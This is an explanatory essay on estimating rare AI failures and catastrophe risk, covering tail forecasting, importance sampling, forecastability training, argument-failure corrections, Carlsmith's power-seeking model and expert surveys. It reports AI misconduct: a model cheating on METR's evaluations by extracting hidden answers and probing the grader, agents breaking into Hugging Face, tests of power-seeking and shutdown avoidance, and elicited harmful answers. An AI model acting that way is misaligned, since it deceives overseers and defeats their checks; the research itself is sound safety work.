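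Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they give a developer false confidence. The lognormal's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, as one would expect from a curve shaped mainly by ordinary queries. The Gumbel-tail method tended to forecast too high. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the Gumbel-tail method's average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, but the lognormal's by less than 0.1.

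The method also worked on misaligned actions, which are choices that conflict with what the developer wants, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Jones and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions about such actions under 100,000 different sets of instructions. The method's forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal. Its advantage shrank when no set of instructions in the test had made the model choose the misaligned action, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The average errors were then 0.14 and 0.18. The researchers caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in an open-ended task.

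These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and the trend may change beyond the data, as it may for terrorist attacks. The forecasts also assumed that users would send the same mix of queries as the testers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people who want harmful answers may adapt their queries to the model, and that users may put a more capable model to new uses.

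### Estimating the risk of a single query

The forecasts depend on good estimates of the elicitation probabilities. Calculating the probability of one exact output takes little compute, but it misses harmful answers that are worded differently. Sampling only one answer per request can also miss harmful behavior. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark to five models that developers had trained to refuse them. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The share rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

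Another AI model judged which answers were harmful. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. But if the judge made mistakes equally often on every model's answers, Olmo-3-7B's result means that false alarms could account for at most 17.9% of requests, so most of the 74% would be real.

To avoid generating 10,000 answers for every query, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample from a less safe comparison model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference. If p(x) is the probability that the model under test gives output x, q(x) is the same probability for the comparison model, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k sampled outputs is

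estimated probability of harm = (1/k) × the sum of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose the comparison model gives harmful answers half the time, and each of these answers is 5,000 times less likely under the model being tested. About 500 of 1,000 samples will be harmful, and each gets a weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is (500 × 1/5,000) / 1,000, or one in 10,000. If the researchers had drawn 1,000 samples from the tested model itself, they would have had a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

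Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The reduction was largest for the rarest behaviours.

Importance sampling is right on average, but it can have the same problem as the average of a fat-tailed record. Suppose the tested model gives two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of one in 20,000, and the comparison model gives one kind half the time but the other only once in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss the rarer kind, and the estimate will be about half the true value. If the rarer kind appears once, its weight p/q is 5, and the estimate will be about 50 times too high. A good comparison model therefore has to fail in the same ways as the tested model, but more often.

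Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per query and found close agreement for most queries. But they left out queries whose samples contained no harmful answer, so the check provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000. Even for a probability of one in 1,000, 10,000 samples give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%.

An accurate estimate for one request may also be of little use for predicting the risk from a very similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways that were not meant to trick the model being tested. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from below one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording.

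They then used estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, with good results. This was easier than forecasting what real users will ask, because both groups contained rewordings of the same requests.

Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so outsiders can't apply this version if the developer keeps them private. Schwarzer and Niekum also object that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. This matters little if a failure is a paragraph of text on a researcher's screen, but much more if it is an action by an agent with internet access. Extrapolation avoids this danger because it needs only the scores of queries that didn't lead to a failure.

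### Why the straight line can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of the Gumbel-tail forecast into

forecast − actual highest score = noise + curvature − missing kinds of input,

plus a remainder that is small for some tails but not for others. The noise comes from using only a few test scores. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from its scale. With ten scores it tends to make the forecast too high, because the fit treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event when it is often rarer than that. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too high about two-thirds of the time.

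The curvature term depends on the model. A straight-line forecast is too low if scores climb faster as queries become rarer, and too high if they level off. A more flexible curve, such as the generalised Pareto distribution, can reduce this error.

A fitted curve cannot correct for a kind of input that the test lacks. If one query in 10,000 belongs to a much riskier kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a million queries from users will contain about 100. A curve fitted to a test with none describes only the common queries. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about each piece of information in the same way, so their tests were less likely to lack an important kind, which may be one reason underestimates were fairly uncommon.

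Real queries are more varied. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply to each one begins with an offensive word. For eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, they used samples of 44 prompts to forecast the highest probability among various numbers of later prompts. Every model's typical forecast was too low for at least some of those numbers. Where the forecast was furthest off, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

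A test of 44 prompts is very small, and picking each model's worst point makes the errors look as large as possible. With larger tests, the error sometimes changed direction. For a similar score on one model, the forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. In tests of 5,000 prompts, they were too high on average for four of five scores, including the length of the reply. A developer doesn't know the size or even the direction of the error, so she can't make the forecasts safe by multiplying them all by a fixed number.

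A change in what users ask can be just as hard to detect. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that test scores and scores after release can have almost identical distributions by two standard statistical measures, yet the highest score reached over a large number of queries can differ by any amount. A developer can therefore confirm that her test closely resembles real use overall and still learn nothing about the worst case.

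### Training models to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the straight line fits it, rather than changing the forecasting method. Their approach, forecastability training, repeatedly splits a set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, forecasts the highest scores in the deployment from the test, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's error.

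Training only for accurate forecasts could make the model less safe, because training can correct a forecast that is too low by raising the risk of the test inputs. This happened in an experiment in which a model had to keep a password secret. Without safeguards, the method reduced the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of revealing the password from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method prevents this by blocking any training signal that would raise an input's risk score.

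With that safeguard, forecastability training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords the model had not seen in training. Training the model to reveal the password less often reduced the error less than sixfold, although it lowered the highest risk about as much as forecastability training did. In a simulated maze with rare traps, however, forecastability training reduced the error 14-fold, and ordinary training for better performance did equally well.

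Results on real prompts are more modest. The first attempt on WildChat made the models useless, with most of their replies to ordinary prompts consisting of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count the better forecasts from those runs as evidence. A gentler version of the training kept the replies normal, cut the squared error to about a third, and improved the forecasts on 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

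A model might also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. The password score measured only the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later instead. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of one model. The original version revealed the password in 388 replies, and the trained version in none.

This is encouraging, but the largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and the training covered the same kinds of input as the final test. The method needs examples of the rare, dangerous inputs during training. It could help a developer who knows what these inputs look like but expects future tests to be too small to include them. The training can't make the model's response predictable for kinds of input that nobody has thought of.

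### Estimating tail risk from a model's internals

Some models might behave well only because they recognise a test. Their elicitation probabilities would be low in the test and high in real use, so extrapolating from the test would underestimate the risk. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour from the structure of the network, without having to find an input that causes it.

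Suppose a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 features of the network are strongly active at once. If each feature is active one time in 100, and the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. No feasible amount of sampling could measure a probability that small. But this estimate depends heavily on the features being independent. If the same cause activates all 20, the probability could be as high as one in 100. A useful estimation method would have to find such shared causes inside the network.

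The proposal also needs a detector for catastrophic actions, and the Alignment Research Center wrote that it did not know how to build one with the properties it wanted. The Center's early estimates were no better than those from importance sampling.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted the more concrete goal of matching or outperforming random sampling. Its *Competing with sampling* describes an algorithm that would calculate a neural network's expected rate of catastrophic outputs from an explanation of the network's structure. That explanation could be as large as the network and impossible for a person to understand.

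Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this goal for a very simple case, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, a basic type of neural network) with random weights and inputs. Their algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, approximate averages, correlations and departures from the normal distribution, without ever running the network on an input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

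The new algorithm's advantage over sampling was even larger for rare outputs. Sampling N inputs gives almost no information about events with a probability far below 1/N. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm, using a similar amount of computation, sometimes came within 30% of the true value for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N.

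However, the method assumes random weights. Training creates structure that the algorithm doesn't track, and the Alignment Research Center says that any practical use requires handling trained networks. The result shows that estimating tail risk without sampling is possible in principle, but the method can't yet do this for any AI system that people use.

### From a harmful output to a catastrophe

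All these methods estimate how often a model produces a specified kind of output, such as an exact sentence, an answer that a judge rates as harmful, or a reply that begins with an offensive word. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, an analyst also needs the chance that such an output leads to one, and sampling more answers from the model doesn't measure that chance. For dangerous information, it depends on whether the person asking has the skill, materials and intention to use the answer, whether the answer adds anything to what she could have found elsewhere, and whether anyone stops her.

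Suppose a developer forecasts 1,000 dangerous answers a year, correct to within a factor of ten, and believes that each has between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a million deaths. The expected number of catastrophes a year is then between one hundredth and one ten-billionth, a range of eight orders of magnitude. A perfect forecast of the number of dangerous answers would narrow that range only to six orders of magnitude.

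The gap is wider for agents, which can cause harm through a long series of actions, none of which looks dangerous alone. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted together when they broke into Hugging Face, and the elicitation probability of a single reply would not have measured that risk. Angell and colleagues suggest extending importance sampling to longer conversations, but this would also require a model of how the user responds at each step.

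The forecasts are more useful for comparing two versions of a model. If a new version gives dangerous answers a hundred times less often, and each one is no more likely to lead to a catastrophe than before, the risk from such answers falls at least a hundredfold, even if nobody knows how large it was. But if the new version is more capable, each dangerous answer may be more useful for causing harm, and the risk could then fall by less than the number of dangerous answers does.

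## When the model behind the estimate may be wrong

Forecasts from tests go wrong when real queries include kinds that the test lacked, and the interval around the forecast does not account for this. All intervals have the same limit, because the analyst computes them by assuming that her model is right. Suppose a 95% interval would contain the true value 95% of the time if the model were adequate, and she gives the model an 80% chance of being adequate. She can then be sure only that the interval has at least a 76% chance of containing the true value (0.8 × 95%). The chance may be higher, since a wrong model can give a right answer by luck, but her calculation does not show how much higher.

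### An argument that gives one in a billion

The same reasoning applies to a single probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that calculates a 10^−9 chance of some disaster, or one in a billion. The figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

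where the vertical bar means "given". The report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the disaster has a probability of 1% if it is. Then

P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10^−5.

The total is one in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a better calculation that lowered the calculated figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total. Ord and colleagues use one in 1,000 for both unknowns in their example, which gives a total of about one in a million.

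Ord and colleagues start with retractions to estimate how often published arguments fail. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat these rates as a lower bound. Simple calculations also go wrong: hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

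An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory failed in the nineteenth century when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15. If an argument has a 99.9% chance of using an adequate theory, a 99% chance of applying it through an adequate model and a 99.9% chance of containing no serious error in the calculations, it has a 1.2% chance of failing in at least one of these ways.

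These error rates are only a rough guide to P(not A), which is the chance of a flaw serious enough to make the calculated probability worthless. A rounding error in a medical paper rarely reverses its conclusion. Castle Bravo is better evidence, because its designers were experts who knew the stakes were high and still missed the source of most of the bomb's energy.

### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, reasoning that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without visible disasters. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance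 of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the 2 in a billion bound.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case. It didn't account for a survivorship effect like the anthropic shadow, since observers always find their own planet intact. But their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion a year, which is lower than the original bound. This episode shows that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument, though such a flaw doesn't mean the machine is dangerous.

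The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider was that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 2008 Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments against this, each needed only if the previous one failed. First, any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. Second, if it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and the Earth's long exposure to cosmic rays suggests that charged black holes of this kind are harmless. Third, if it were both stable and neutral, it would either grow too slowly to matter or belong to a type that would long ago have destroyed dense stars that we still observe. If the three arguments were independent and each had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all of them failed would be one in a million. They share some physics, so the true figure is probably higher.

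Ord and colleagues praised this approach but thought the safety report should not settle the question. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the second term of the formula would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good argument for a number that low.

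*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster, although Mangano once mentioned a probability below 10^−40 in a talk. That figure could be calculated correctly within a theory, but no one could reasonably hold it as a credence, because the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw would also have to be below 10^−40.

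### Guessing what happens if the argument fails

The obvious objection to the formula is that P(X|not A) is itself a guess. In the first example, a guess of 1% raised the total to one in 100,000, but a guess of one in 100 million would have left it at almost exactly one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use for the colliders.

They reply that when a calculated probability is extremely low, almost any guess will be higher, so the correction should be upward even if its size is unclear. They also apply this reasoning to their own method, which corrects the report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. If a reader thought there was a 90% chance that the method was wrong and the report's figure should be taken at face value, and gave the corrected figure the remaining 10%, the combined estimate would still be about one in 10 million.

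This reply shows that the calculated figure is too low, but it doesn't provide a replacement. A sensible starting point for P(X|not A) is the probability the analyst would have given before she heard the argument, because learning that the argument is flawed puts her roughly back where she was. For a new kind of collider, that probability is small because few machines could plausibly destroy a planet, but any particular value is hard to defend.

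For AI, correcting for a possible flaw in the argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it, because many estimates are not tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point in reply to the worry that taking small probabilities seriously would prohibit almost everything. Suppose an argument gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, but has a 40% chance of being flawed, in which case the probability is 1%. The formula gives 12.4%. Now suppose a developer's safety argument puts the risk from a new model at 1 in 10,000, but has a 5% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 2%. The formula gives about 0.11%, eleven times the developer's figure. In both cases, allowing for error moves the estimate towards what the analyst would have believed without the argument.

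### How an unknown variance fattens a tail

An analyst can sometimes include her uncertainty about a model in the calculation. Suppose she knows that a quantity follows a normal distribution, but has only ten observations from which to estimate its mean and standard deviation. She wants the probability that the next observation will be extremely high. The simple method treats her estimate s as the true standard deviation σ, which ignores the possibility that σ may be larger than s, making an extreme observation far more likely.

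To allow for this, she averages the normal distribution over the plausible values of σ. Let w be 1/σ², and let x be the distance of the next observation from the sample mean, divided by √1.1 because the sample mean is uncertain too. If she knew w, the density of x would be proportional to

√w × e^(−wx²/2).

She starts from a flat prior on the logarithm of σ, a standard choice. After ten observations, the density of w is proportional to

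w^(7/2) × e^(−9s²w/2).

The 9 appears because estimating the mean uses up one of the ten observations. Multiplying the two expressions and integrating over w gives a density for x proportional to (9s² + x²)^(−5). With t = x/s, this is proportional to

(1 + t²/9)^(−5),

which is Student's t distribution with nine degrees of freedom. For large t, its survival function falls as t^(−9). The normal distribution has a thin tail, but not knowing its variance has produced a fat one with a tail index of 9.

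| Size of the event (t) | Chance if σ is known (normal) | Chance if σ is estimated from ten observations | How many times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 26 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 134 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 2,700 | about 1,300 |

The correction makes little difference near the centre of the distribution. A 95% interval has to extend 2.26 estimated standard deviations each way instead of 1.96. But the correction raises the estimated probability of a five-standard-deviation event more than a thousandfold. An analyst can therefore have a nearly correct 95% interval and still get the probability of an extreme event badly wrong.

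The tail gets fatter with fewer observations. Four observations give a tail index of 3, and two give an index of 1, where the mean is infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman used this result in his work on the expected harm from climate change. But the t distribution corrects only for the unknown mean and variance. The analyst still assumes that the quantity is normal and that the next observation will come from the same distribution as the first ten.

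### One test of an AI system, three answers

An analyst can't easily average over a modelling choice when it concerns what the data mean. METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

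The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out how METR would test the final one. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model that it had tested with the same setup, and published three estimates in June:

| How METR counted attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
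|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | – |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have completed the tasks it cheated on honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could. Leaving those attempts out treats the remaining tasks as representative, but it also removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

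The interval of 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other two estimates. Scoring more tasks by the usual rule would narrow it but wouldn't show whether the rule was right. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

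### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

Causal models of AI catastrophe contain many more choices of this kind. The analyst divides the route to catastrophe into steps, estimates the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities. The best-known example is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which defines catastrophe as AI systems permanently taking power away from humanity by 2070, rather than by a threshold number of deaths.

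Carlsmith estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by multiplying the probabilities of six steps. First, people become able to build highly capable AI systems at an affordable cost. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes these as systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. Second, people have strong incentives to build such systems. Third, systems that don't seek power against their designers' wishes are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive. Fourth, some systems in use seek power in damaging ways. Fifth, this grows until humanity has permanently lost control. Sixth, the loss of control amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%.

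Froolow's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist, tests what happens when the probability of each step is uncertain. He asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probabilities of a modified set of steps, assuming that somebody builds AGI.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
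| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately tells the AGI to cause a catastrophe | 62.5% |
| The AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six (product) | 18.7% |

He included the third step to estimate only the risk from out-of-control AI, not from deliberate misuse. When he asked the same people directly for the overall probability, their answers averaged 23.2%.

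Froolow then drew one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The arithmetic mean was about 9.7%, more than three times the median.

An invented example shows why the mean and the median differ. Each of six steps has a probability of either 30% or 90%, both values are equally likely, and the steps are independent. The average for each step is 60%. In a typical case, three steps are low and three are high, and the product is 0.3³ × 0.9³, or 2.0%. In one case in 64, all six are high and the product is 53%. Rare high products like this one raise the mean to 4.7%, well above the median of 2.0%.

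But an analyst who ignored the uncertainty and multiplied the six averages would also get 4.7% (0.6^6). When the steps are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. Uncertainty about each step lowers the median but doesn't change the mean.

### Why Froolow reports 1.6%

Froolow's headline estimate is 1.6%, and he concludes that people who study AI risk have been systematically overestimating it. To calculate the 1.6%, he converts each of the 5,000 products into odds (a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4), takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back into a probability. Very small values pull a geometric mean down sharply.

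Critics replied that the arithmetic mean is the right figure for anyone who needs a single probability. Suppose a pharmacist has two unlabelled bottles, one of which kills 1% of patients and the other 50%. A patient who takes a dose from a bottle chosen at random has a 25.5% chance of dying, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and an insurer who used it to set prices would charge too little to cover the claims.

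The critics are right about this. Froolow borrowed his method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a universe that seems to have room for many. The mean can mislead in that case. If a galaxy is equally likely to have a million civilisations or none, the mean is half a million, but there is a 50% chance that it has none. In the AI case, the quantity with the wide distribution is itself a probability of catastrophe, so its arithmetic mean is the overall probability of catastrophe.

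The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from the choice of averages. The table uses geometric means of odds, which are higher than arithmetic means when most answers are high. Multiplying the arithmetic means of the six steps gives 9.7%, the same as the mean of the 5,000 products, while the geometric mean of the products is 1.6%. The 1.6% figure also depends on a few very low answers, and it rises to about 7% without the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question.

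Geometric means are better justified for pooling different experts' forecasts than for averaging the 5,000 products, which are not anyone's forecasts. Each product multiplies one person's answer for the first step by another person's answer for the second, and so on. This mixing removes any tendency for the same person to be optimistic, or pessimistic, about every step. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers gives products with an arithmetic mean of about 17%, nearly twice the mean of the mixed ones.

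The invented example has the same weakness. Suppose one underlying fact, such as how hard it is to control advanced AI, makes all six steps 90% likely or all six 30% likely, with equal chance. Each step still averages 60%, but the mean product rises from 4.7% to 27%. Whether the steps share a common cause can affect the estimate more than any single step does.

Froolow grants that people could argue about which average represents fair betting odds. He cares more about the distribution, and he recommends spending more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, for example by studying whether people could contain an AI that tried to take power. This is good advice if research could settle the question, but his survey can't show how much there is to discover. One person may answer 50% because she thinks the outcome depends on future accidents, while another may give the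 same answer because she thinks the problem is either easy or nearly impossible. Research could change the second person's estimate a lot, but hardly change the first's.

### What the chain leaves out

All 5,000 products also share the same chain of six steps, all of which must happen before there can be a catastrophe, because Froolow's simulation varies the numbers in the model but not its structure. He says his results hold only under quite specific assumptions about structure, and that a proper study of alternatives would need an expert in AI risk.

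The structure of a model can matter more than the numbers put into it. If a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with a probability of 80% given the earlier ones, its probability is 0.8^6, or 26%. If safety instead requires six things to go right, with the same probabilities, then the probability of safety is 26% and that of catastrophe is 74%. People who think that a catastrophe needs an unusual run of failures prefer the first structure, while those who expect many separate ways for AI to go wrong find the second more natural.

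A single chain also describes a single attempt. If companies build ten systems, each with an independent 5% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 40%. If instead the systems share a weakness, so that either all ten escape or none do, the chance is still 5%.

Carlsmith limited his model to systems that seek power, and he wrote that there are many other reasons to worry about AI. His 5% is therefore an estimate for one route, and a person who accepted all six of his numbers should give a higher probability to an AI catastrophe of any kind. The argument-failure formula can give a rough idea of how much higher. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that his chain covers every serious route, in which case the risk is 5%, and that the risk is 20% if it doesn't. Her total is 11%, and most of it comes from routes outside the model.

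### How recent risk models treat their own errors

Researchers have since built more detailed models, mostly for harms that are easier to count than human extinction. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the yearly harm from AI-assisted attacks as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success.

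Experts estimate each factor first without AI and then with it, giving a most likely value and an interval each time. A computer then draws a random value for every factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The result is a distribution of yearly damage, which supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance of losses above $1 billion".

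*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks. One specialist reviewed each baseline model. For one scenario, a panel of cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI helps the attackers. The researchers also tried using language models as estimators to cover more scenarios.

Murray and colleagues believe their intervals and simulations let them make overall claims with high confidence, but that confidence can extend only to the uncertainty they included. Monte Carlo simulation carries the experts' doubts about each number through to the final distribution, but every draw uses the same equation and the same list of scenarios. Running it a million times instead of a thousand makes the distribution smoother but doesn't make the equation more accurate.

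*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods for updating experts' judgement with new test results. Bayes' rule shifts probability among the possibilities that the modellers included, so it can't assign any to a route to catastrophe that they left out. A surprising result may still prompt them to look for missing routes.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They say that most current models assume the parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Modelling such links is laborious, since five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Adding these links can also introduce numbers so uncertain that the model is no better than before.

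Jackson and colleagues point out that asking AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems is circular, and that the answers reflect the training data. Language models that learned from much the same text also can't be treated as independent experts.

The main proposal for dealing with model error is to build several models with different structures and compare the results. Weather forecasters combine models using Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models whose past forecasts were more accurate. AI risk modellers can also average their models, but they can't weight them by past accuracy because there have been no AI catastrophes against which to score the forecasts. Agreement between models is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. If every model assumes that the steps leading to a catastrophe are independent, for example, all their estimates may be too low for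 the same reason.

Many workshop participants saw current models as lower bounds, because each covers only some of the ways AI could cause harm. That is right if the estimates for the included scenarios are accurate. But most of the models describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, and real defenders adapt, so these estimates may be too high. Nobody can tell from the models alone which error is larger.

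Modellers may still be able to rank precautions. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can produce very different estimates of expected damage but the same ranking of two safeguards. Modellers can also use sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time to see how the result changes, to find which of the model's existing inputs most need better evidence. It can't identify inputs that the model leaves out.

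Some predictions can be checked before any catastrophe. If a model implies that AI will increase yearly losses from cyberattacks tenfold, but losses stay flat, Murray and colleagues would treat that as a reason to review the model. Ord and colleagues likewise suggest comparing a risk estimate with the smaller, more common disasters it predicts. This is the best test available, and it can expose a bad model, but passing it is weaker evidence about the far tail. A model could predict ordinary cyberattacks accurately and still be wrong about one that kills a million people.

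## What expert probabilities of AI catastrophe show

Many of the numbers in these risk models come from experts' judgement, but an analyst can also skip the model and ask experts directly how likely a catastrophe is. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

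### What experts have answered since 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For several months, AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) tried to persuade one another, with prizes for succeeding, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) reports that a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

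In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%. After eight weeks of reading and debate, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. A large part of the disagreement was about how soon AI would cause harm, because the groups were much closer on the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. The sceptics' median for that was about 30% and the concerned group's was about 40%.

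Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In October 2023, 2,778 of them responded, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

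The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members responded between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate probabilities for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 ("slow" progress) and one in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks ("rapid" progress).

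| Who answered, and when | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Sceptics, 2023, after the debate | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023, after the debate | The same | 20% |
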